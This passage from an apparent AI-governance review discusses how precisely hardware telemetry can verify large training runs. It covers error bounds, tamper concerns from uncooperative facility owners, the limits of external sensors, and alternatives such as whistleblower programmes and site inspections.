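A verifier who wants to rule out a run of fixed size needs better relative precision as the facility grows, because the same relative error leaves more computation unaccounted for. Kimpson and colleagues reached a bound of 5.9% under their strictest conditions. For 100,000 H100s running at their peak rate for 30 days, that bound would leave up to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs unaccounted for, more than the whole 280-billion-parameter run in Shavit's example. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that a result from A100s carries over to H100s and that the undeclared work ran at full speed.

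A more basic objection is that an uncooperative owner can make the readings unreliable. Rahman and Tajdari's accuracy figures assume hardware that protects the counters, signs the data in transit and guarantees that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson and colleagues point out that the necessary protections don't exist yet. External sensors avoid the owner's software, but both published experiments with current probes used a single GPU, and Kimpson's used a model with only 168 million parameters. Neither shows how well a probe would work on a server with eight GPUs or a cluster that serves many models at once.

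For now, coarse telemetry can support strong conclusions about a large job when the verifier or a neutral party controls the readings. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around both on-chip and external monitoring until research on them advances substantially. They suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as measures that need less preparation. Site inspections are also possible today, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.
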